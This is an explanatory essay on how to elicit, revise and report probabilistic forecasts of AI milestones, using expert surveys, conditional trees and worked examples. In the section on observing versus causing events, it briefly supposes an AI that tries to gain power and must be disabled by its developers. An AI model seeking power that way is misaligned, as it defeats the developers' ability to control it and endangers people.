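Choosing which events to name is difficult. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a method for finding good ones. A conditional tree is a diagram of events leading to an outcome people care about, each marked with how much it would change the probability of what follows. Here the outcome was human extinction caused by AI before 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their forecast. The researchers then wrote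 75 questions about those events.

McCaslin and colleagues judged the questions by their *value of information*, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. The table below applies this idea to the invented forecast of 40% by 2030. The last column gives the average share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove, with uncertainty measured as p(1 − p), as before.

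| Event | Chance that it happens | Chance by 2030 if it does | Chance by 2030 if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could go either way | 50% | 60% | 20% | 17% |
| Dramatic but unlikely | 2% | 90% | 39% | 2% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 41% | 21% | 0.8% |

The dramatic event would change the forecast most if it happened, but it probably won't, and if it doesn't, the forecaster will have learned almost nothing. How much the forecaster learns also depends on the target year. Suppose the forecaster gives 70% by 2040, and the event in the first row would change that to 78% or 62%, depending on whether it happened. Learning the outcome would then remove only 3% of the uncertainty about 2040.

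The researchers compared 13 of their own questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Eight superforecasters said how they would revise their extinction forecasts depending on the answer to each question. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the researchers' questions were nine times as informative on average. Even so, the best of them, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, would remove only 6.3% of the uncertainty. The best popular question would remove 0.28%, and one about machines matching human intelligence would remove 0.14%.

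The superforecasters spent at most a minute on each question, so the exact figures don't mean much. They were also predicting how they would react, which nobody can check until the questions resolve. But popular questions seem to be a poor guide to distant outcomes, presumably because people choose them for being interesting in themselves. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) let the public forecast extinction, four of the most informative earlier events, and extinction conditional on each event.

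An event that is informative to one person may be useless to another. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI mostly wanted to know how research on controlling it would turn out, while sceptics mostly wanted to see whether AI would show dangerous abilities in practice. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* adds that people who disagree often see the world so differently that questions built around one person's view miss what matters to the other.

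Other facts do little to settle the disagreement because each side can fit them into its own view. *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues) reports that some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as one more software tool.

The event also has to be measurable. In late 2025 LEAP's median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of a programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so the score is weak evidence of five years' progress in a few weeks. A reader commented under the post that earlier models had solved three of the problems between them, though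 none had solved more than one.

Outsiders must also be able to see the result. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A forecaster who had promised to revise a forecast according to that evidence would have to rely on METR's judgment of it.

### The pilot survey on automated research

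Around the time of GPT-5's release, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried out conditional questions about AI research on 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that *effective compute* would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

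The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups then forecast again, assuming that by 2027 AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. METR concluded that seeing AI do such projects would resolve most of the disagreement.

It would do so only if AI succeeded. If both groups had given success a 30% chance, then by the averaging rule the experts would say 19.8% after a failure and the superforecasters 3.7%. They would be further apart than before, with the experts' figure more than five times as high.

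A failure would also make oddly little difference to the experts' forecasts, since AI that can't complete a month-long project seems much less likely to triple the speed of research. Perhaps they were nearly certain of success, in which case the rare failure could matter a lot. Or some experts may have moved in opposite directions without this showing in the medians, which don't have to obey the averaging rule. METR warned that some of the group figures were fragile, and with eight experts, one or two people can change a median considerably.

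High scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research problems, made little difference to either group because many people already expected AI to beat humans on it by 2027. This is the almost certain event from the table above. Agreement among a panel of experts that AI could replace human researchers had a larger effect, at least on the experts, who then thought a tripling was more likely than not. Some superforecasters still doubted that a tripling would happen.

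The two groups disagreed far more about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. For each event, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, so the gap remained. The experts generally took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes even if AGI had arrived. Evidence about the speed of AI research is therefore unlikely to settle the disagreement.

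Part of the pilot's main question may resolve before 2029. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic had been improving its AI about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year before. The pilot's baseline is the slower average rate from 2018 to 2024. If AI was already improving at 1.5 times that rate in 2025, Anthropic has reached the threefold rate and needs to keep it up until October 2027. The comparison is rough because METR used an index of capabilities instead of effective compute.

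Public models still seem unable to do the month-long projects, judging by the time horizons of up to 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported. Anthropic's internal models may be better. But if much of the acceleration has come before AI can do a month of open-ended research, it depended less on that ability than the superforecasters' answers suggest.

### Observing an event and causing it

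"If X happens, my forecast will be Y" can mean that the forecaster will say Y after seeing X, or that causing X would change the probability of the outcome to Y. McCaslin and colleagues asked only about the first meaning. One of their questions was whether, by 2050, AI developers would have to disable or destroy an AI that had tried to gain power, at a cost of more than $5 million. Experts said that this would make them more worried about extinction. The shutdown would be a sign that dangerous AI existed, even though it would probably reduce the risk.

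Benchmarks can mislead in the same way. A forecaster might promise to shorten their timelines if AI passes a test by the end of 2027. If a company trains a model for that test, the model may pass without being much better at anything else. One participant in the pilot worried about this with RE-Bench and compared it to schools that teach to the test.

The AI Futures Project's November calculation also treats the acceleration as an observation, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's finding. In those futures, AI usually had better research judgement by September 2026 than the group had assumed, typically matching a median human researcher. Selecting futures with the acceleration therefore also selects for its likely cause in the model, better judgement, which makes the superhuman researcher arrive earlier. If a company had produced the same acceleration by buying more chips,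 the calculation would give dates that were too early.

Forecasts that assume no slowdown are open to both readings. Take the fast and slow worlds from earlier, which are equally likely and give the milestone an 80% and a 10% chance by 2030. Suppose governments decide in 2027 whether to slow AI down, with a 60% chance of doing so in the fast world, where AI alarms them, and 10% in the slow one. If 2027 ends and they have left AI alone, the fast world now has a probability of only 31%:

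(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.31

The chance of the milestone by 2030 is then about 32%. If governments had been unable to step in, whatever AI was like, their inaction would be no evidence about which world this is, and the chance would be 45%. Both figures are correct answers to "How likely is the milestone by 2030 if nobody slows AI down?" The AI Futures Project's condition, progress as fast as is technically feasible, corresponds to the 45% figure.

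## How to report a change across target years

A forecast with clear conditions can still mislead readers. Around the start of 2026, the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post reported that the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts later. The forecasts had moved later, but the group complained that the newspapers had compared two different kinds of date. The 2027 in *AI 2027* was a most likely year. The newspapers compared it with a date from the group's new forecasting model, and the Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median. His median had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Measuring from 2027 instead adds another year to the apparent delay.

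The model's date wasn't a true median either, because the group had run the model once with every input at its median value, and the result can differ greatly from the median of many runs. In the earlier example of a two-stage milestone, setting both stages to their medians gives four years, but the median for the whole milestone is seven. The group's website also used Lifland's inputs by default, and the newspapers mistook the result for Kokotajlo's view.

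The group admitted that it hadn't made its old medians or its new most likely year easy to find. Lifland still seemed relaxed about the difference between a median and a most likely year in August 2026, when he said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that people could debate whether the scenario's dates meant "the median or the mode or whatever". The newspapers would have had much less excuse if every date had come with a forecaster's name and the word "median" or "most likely".

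### A share of votes reported as a probability

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute made a different mistake with its own data, reporting a predicted share of a panel as a probability. It had asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid", at the end of 2030, as the best description of AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported in *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* as the average expert giving a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks.

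Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest something slower. This expert answers 23% but sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". Another expert thinks there is a 23% chance that AI transforms the world and everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. This expert might also answer 23%, the average, or might answer 0%, the most likely result. Elections have the same problem, because someone who is sure that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is also sure that the candidate will win.

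The institute asked in this way because the panel's vote in 2030 will produce a definite number, and the institute can then reward people whose answers were close to it. After readers complained, it rewrote the result in December to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The original wording would also have made later changes easy to misread. If the average rises to 35% next year, the experts may have become more confident of rapid progress, or they may just expect their colleagues to be more easily impressed.

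Another weakness of the three scenarios was that experts who expected less progress than the "slow" one still had to choose it. The "slow" scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. A commenter under *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a general household robot until mid-2032.

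### A prediction with no probability

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, noted that "we expect" suggests a probability above 50%, but that elsewhere the company used words like "could", which might mean 25%. He assumed 50%, wrote a definition, and chose a date for checking the prediction, which fails if AI clearly can't automate AI research, among other things, by the start of July 2027.

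How much the outcome should count depends on the probability Anthropic didn't give. Greenblatt gave the same prediction a 6% chance. A failure would favour Greenblatt's view over Anthropic's by a factor of 1.9 (94 to 50) if Anthropic meant 50%, 1.25 if it meant 25%, and more than nine if it meant 90%. Without a stated probability, supporters can assume a low one to make a failure look unimportant, and critics a high one to make it look damning.

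A reader of the AI Futures Project's correction suggested that forecasters agree on fixed meanings for words such as "likely". That would help a little, but each word would still have to cover a wide range of probabilities. If "likely" means anything from 60% to 80%, a forecaster's odds could rise by a factor of 2.7 while the forecaster still used the same word.

### The question changes the answer

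Forecasters can also seem to change their minds because they were asked a different question. The 2023 survey of AI researchers from the first section shows how large this effect can be. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran it for AI Impacts, a research project that studies expert opinion on AI, and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For the question about machines doing every task, half of the researchers gave the probability of arrival by each of several fixed years. The other half gave the year by which the probability would reach each of several fixed levels. The survey assigned the formats at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views.

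In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the original survey answers. The table shows how long the median researcher expected to wait.

| Chance of arrival | Researchers who gave years | Researchers who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 40 years |

Researchers who had to give probabilities put the chance within 20 years at 30%, while the others put it at 50%. The odds in the first group are 0.43 times those in the second, a difference as large as the revision a forecaster should make after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than two to one. When Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, they found waits of 17 and 34 years. They had seen a similar effect in 2016 and 2022.

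The 17-year difference between question formats is larger than the 13-year change in the survey's headline date between 2022 and 2023. The headline comparison is still fair because both surveys used both formats. But if the researchers had asked only for probabilities in 2022 and only for years in 2023, much of the apparent revision would have come from the change in format.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". According to its *FAQ*, the questions are almost identical every year, and the project keeps asking them in several ways because the answers have proved sensitive to wording. Each respondent gets the same format throughout.

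Nobody knows which format comes closer to what researchers believe, or whether they have a settled belief at all. But when a survey asks for years, a few enormous answers can distort the mean. In the 2023 survey, the mean answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which also split its respondents between the two formats, AI researchers' answers to one question had a mean of 2074 and a median of about 2050. Extreme answers distort the mean less when a survey asks for probabilities, because those can't go above 100%.

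Estimates of very small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute found that people's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they were asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they were asked for a "1 in X" chance and given examples such as being struck by lightning. One of the institute's researchers has since argued that the problem is mainly with measuring low probabilities, so it may not affect a forecast of 30% or 50%. It could easily affect a forecast that AI has a 1% chance of reaching some milestone next year.

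A forecaster who gave a median year in January and a probability for 2030 in June should be cautious about calling the difference a revision. The safest course is to answer the January question again.

### Ways to state the same change

As the first section described, Brendan Halstead lowered his model's output for Automated Coder. This change is a good test of different reporting formats because no time passed between the two forecasts. The figures below treat the model's "nearly 90%" as 90%.

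| Arrival of Automated Coder | Model | Halstead | Change in points | Odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2030 | 70% | 60% | −10 | 0.64 |
| By January 2035 | 90% | 80% | −10 | 0.44 |
| Between those dates | 20% | 20% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Between those dates, if not before | 67% | 50% | −17 | 0.50 |
| After January 2035 or never | 10% | 20% | +10 | 2.25 |

As before, the odds factors show that Halstead's doubts reduced the odds more for the later date. The window probability (third row) is unchanged, but the lower remaining chance (fourth row) shows that he disagreed with the model about the early 2030s. If Automated Coder hasn't arrived by January 2030, the odds that it will arrive in the next five years are two to one under the model and even under Halstead's forecast. His window probability stayed the same only because he thought the milestone was more likely to still be outstanding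 in 2030.

Reporting the change in the median would be the least informative option here. Both forecasts pass 50% before January 2030, so their medians don't give the chance by 2035.

Percentage points are the right measure for most decisions. Suppose a safeguard would prevent $100 billion of damage if Automated Coder arrives by a certain date, and is useless otherwise. Cutting the chance by ten points lowers the safeguard's expected value by $10 billion, whether the chance started at 70% or 90%. Odds factors are better for judging how strong the evidence must have been, especially near 0% or 100%. Adamczewski found that one of the curves fitted to the 2023 survey turned a researcher's 90% into 99.98%, a change of ten points that multiplied the odds by 777.

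The remaining chance is useful to people whose plans depend on the milestone being late. Someone designing a five-year training course for programmers that starts in 2030 will mostly want to know what happens if Automated Coder hasn't arrived by then. The final row also matters to them, because Halstead doubled the probability that human programmers would still be needed in 2035.

Changes in the most likely year need particular care, because a tiny change in probability can swap the order of two years that are almost equally likely. In 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked Kokotajlo why he had moved his most likely year for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything from 2027 to 2028, just after a strong new model had come out. Kokotajlo had lowered his probability that such AI would arrive by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%. This is a small change, with an odds factor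 of 0.9, that the passing of a few months could explain.

Readers can calculate all of these measures from the old and new chances for two or more dates, but they can't work out those chances from a median or a most likely year. Forecasters should therefore publish the chances, whatever else they add.

### Cotra's 2022 revision

Ajeya Cotra did much of this in 2022, when she updated the forecast for transformative AI that she had made in 2020.

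| Arrival of transformative AI | 2020 | 2022 | Odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 15% | 35% | 3 |
| By 2050 | 50% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Between 2036 and 2050 | 35% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Between 2036 and 2050, if not before | 41% | 38% | 0.9 |

The first two rows are from Cotra, who gave the odds factors herself and called them likelihood ratios. They show that she changed her mind much more about 2036 than about 2050. The last row shows that she hardly changed her mind about what would happen if transformative AI had not arrived by 2036, so nearly all of her revision concerned the years before then.

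She also expressed the change in dates. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040, and the year by which she saw a 15% chance moved from 2036 to 2030, so a headline could have reported a shift of either ten years or six.

Cotra gave probabilities for several dates, so readers could check the shape of her new forecast, which her median alone wouldn't have shown. She pointed out that the probability of transformative AI having arrived rose by an average of just over three percentage points a year from 2030 to 2036, and almost four from 2036 to 2040. From 2040 to 2050, it rose by only one point a year. The chance of transformative AI arriving in a given year, if it hadn't already, was about 6% in the late 2030s and about 2% in the 2040s. Cotra may have meant such a steep drop, or it may have come from choosing round numbers.

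The November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues clearly states its assumption and main evidence, but it is harder to use. It reports that Kokotajlo had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and that all the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027. The two forecasts are for different dates, so readers can't calculate how much anyone's forecast changed.

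The same update gives a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. In the summer, Kokotajlo had given 23% for this kind of AI. His odds rose by a factor of 1.8 if he is now at the bottom of the range, and by a factor of 6.2 if he is at the top. He is the most bullish of the authors, so the larger factor seems more likely, but a table with one row for each author would have shown his actual estimate.

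### A complete example

Suppose a year has passed since the invented forecaster from the first section made the original forecast. The forecaster now publishes this revision:

> I made this forecast on 1 January 2028. It replaces the one I made on 1 January 2027. The milestone is full automation of AI research, which means the leading AI company could dismiss everyone who works on AI research and development without slowing down by more than 5%. I will accept the verdict of an outside evaluator who has seen the company's records. Each year in the table means the end of that year. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

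| Arrival | January 2027 | After a year without arrival | January 2028 | Odds factor from time | Odds factor from evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2028 | 20% | 13% | 14% | 0.60 | 1.1 |
| By 2032 | 45% | 40% | 50% | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| By 2040 | 70% | 67% | 75% | 0.89 | 1.5 |

> A year ago I gave the milestone an 8% chance of arriving in 2027, and it didn't. This lowers all three figures, especially the first. During the year, AI agents finished month-long software projects more often than I expected, which raises the later figures. The agents are still bad at deciding which experiments to run, and I doubt that this will change within twelve months, so the figure for 2028 rises by only one point. In March an evaluator will report whether AI can choose experiments as well as the company's own researchers. I give it a 30% chance of passing. If it passes, I will change my three figures to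 28%, 71% and 82%, and if it doesn't, to 8%, 41% and 72%. If I made this forecast again next week, the two later figures could easily differ by three points.

The column for time shows how much of a change came from the passing of time rather than from news. The chance of arrival by 2028 fell from 20% to 14% because one year was left instead of two, although the news in 2027 slightly favored early arrival. Someone who saw only the fall would assume that the news had been bad for early arrival. To separate the two effects, the forecaster must have written down the chance for 2027 beforehand, which here was 8%. The earlier formula for a wait with no arrival then gives the odds factor for time, which for 2028 is 1 − 8/20 = 0.60.

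The remaining chance also separates them, because a quiet year doesn't change it for any later window. For 2029 to 2032, it was 31% on the first day of 2027, as worked out in the first section, and still 31% on the last day, before the forecaster took account of the year's evidence. That evidence accounts for the whole increase to the current 36/86, or 42%.

The forecaster's median has moved from 2034 to the end of 2032. A newspaper could correctly report that the forecaster's timelines had shortened, and a reader worried about 2028 would then draw the wrong conclusion. The public version needs only two sentences:

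> Compared with a year ago, I think AI is less likely to take over AI research by the end of 2028 (14%, down from 20%), but more likely to do so by the end of 2032 (50%, up from 45%). This assumes nobody deliberately slows AI down.

The paragraph about March follows the averaging rule. For 2032, for example, 0.3 × 71% + 0.7 × 41% = 50%. If a forecaster doesn't name early signs, other people have to invent them. Greenblatt did this for Anthropic by compressing the timeline of *AI 2027* to 60% of its length. In his version, by September 2026 AI would succeed at most engineering tasks that take people many months. Public models seem well short of that, but Anthropic could fairly reply that the prediction was Greenblatt's.

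### Are the figures too exact?

Admitting a figure's weakness in the same sentence is a good defence against the objection that a number like 14% implies knowledge nobody has. Greenblatt did this in his April 2026 revision for Redwood Research, where he called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that more thought could shift them. Readers get his best estimate on the day and learn how firmly he holds it. If he had written only that automation by 2028 was "possible but unlikely", he could have used the same words before and after his probability nearly doubled.

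Rounding distorts the odds more when a probability is close to 0% or 100%. Rounding a probability near 50% to the nearest five points changes the odds by about a tenth at most, but rounding 7% up to 10% multiplies them by 1.5. Halstead's "nearly 90%" has the same problem. If the model's figure was 88% rather than 90%, his odds factor for 2035 was 0.55 instead of 0.44, and the model's remaining chance for the early 2030s was 60% instead of 67%.

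Subtraction makes rounding errors worse. Suppose a forecaster gives 45% by 2032 and 50% by 2034, both rounded to the nearest five. The window probability for 2033 and 2034 looks like 5%, but it could be anything from almost 0% to almost 10%. Forecasters who expect readers to calculate windows should publish unrounded figures in a table, even if they round in the text.

The critics are right that exact figures make it easy to read too much into small changes, as the question about Kokotajlo's two-point cut shows. The sentence about making the forecast again next week is meant to prevent this. To work out what it should say, a forecaster can put the numbers away for a week and then estimate them again from scratch.

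Giving a range instead, such as "10% to 20%", is often less clear, though it sounds more modest. The 35% to 65% from Lifland and colleagues, for example, could be the spread between their individual estimates or the uncertainty in each one. A group should give its median and say how far its members disagree. LEAP's median was 60% for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less.

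### Readers who want one date

Adamczewski advises against giving only a median, even though most people who ask about AI timelines want a single year and may lose interest if they get a table. His short version of the 2023 survey combines the questions about tasks and occupations, and says that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably (80%) will be by 2103. Two dates take up little more room than one, and they show how uncertain the forecast is.

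People who report only one figure can also choose the one they like. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported when AI would do all tasks or all occupations. Six of them gave only the date for tasks, which was 69 years earlier than the date for occupations. This selective reporting is his main reason for combining the two questions, although the combined figure describes a milestone that nobody was asked about.

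In the discussion under his essay on broad timelines, Toby Ord suggested telling policymakers that leading forecasters expect transformative AI to arrive before 2040, though not with certainty, and "can't rule out" an arrival before 2030. He thinks scientists shouldn't follow their usual rule of staying silent until their evidence is strong when the stakes are so high and governments need whatever evidence there is.

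Ord's sentence is easy to remember and much better than a single date. It is less useful for reporting a change, because "can't rule out" fits both a 3% chance and a 30% chance, so a forecaster could move from one to the other without changing the wording. Adding numbers solves this. For instance, Ord's own forecast could become "about a one-in-five chance by 2031, and more likely than not by 2040".

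Commenters under the essay also argued about which date to choose if there can be only one. One worried that if 2027 is uneventful, the public will decide that AI forecasters are always wrong. Another thought it more prudent to warn people about a serious danger that might come early, even if it probably won't. Giving a probability with the date addresses both concerns. "A 14% chance by the end of 2028" still warns people, and an uneventful 2028 wouldn't discredit it.

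If an editor insists on a single figure, the best choice is usually the probability for the date that matters to the audience. A government planning its next budget might need the chance by 2028, while a student choosing a degree might need the chance by 2032. In the example above, those two chances moved in opposite directions.

### Is it worth the effort?

Filling in the table after a new model should be manageable for a forecaster with a full-time job, because most of the example is arithmetic or text that stays the same from one forecast to the next. The forecaster only has to supply three new probabilities, a chance for the coming year and a few sentences of reasons. A revision smaller than the forecaster's usual week-to-week variation can wait.

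Not keeping records can create more work later. When Lifland reconstructed the AI Futures Project's old forecasts, he had forgotten exactly why he made two of his revisions in 2024, one of which moved his median by twelve years.

Some forecasters have only thought about a median, so their probabilities for other years feel made up to them. They can start by estimating the chance by a date two years away and by one fifteen years away, then check what these imply about the years between. If the result looks absurd, they have found a problem that was already in their forecast.
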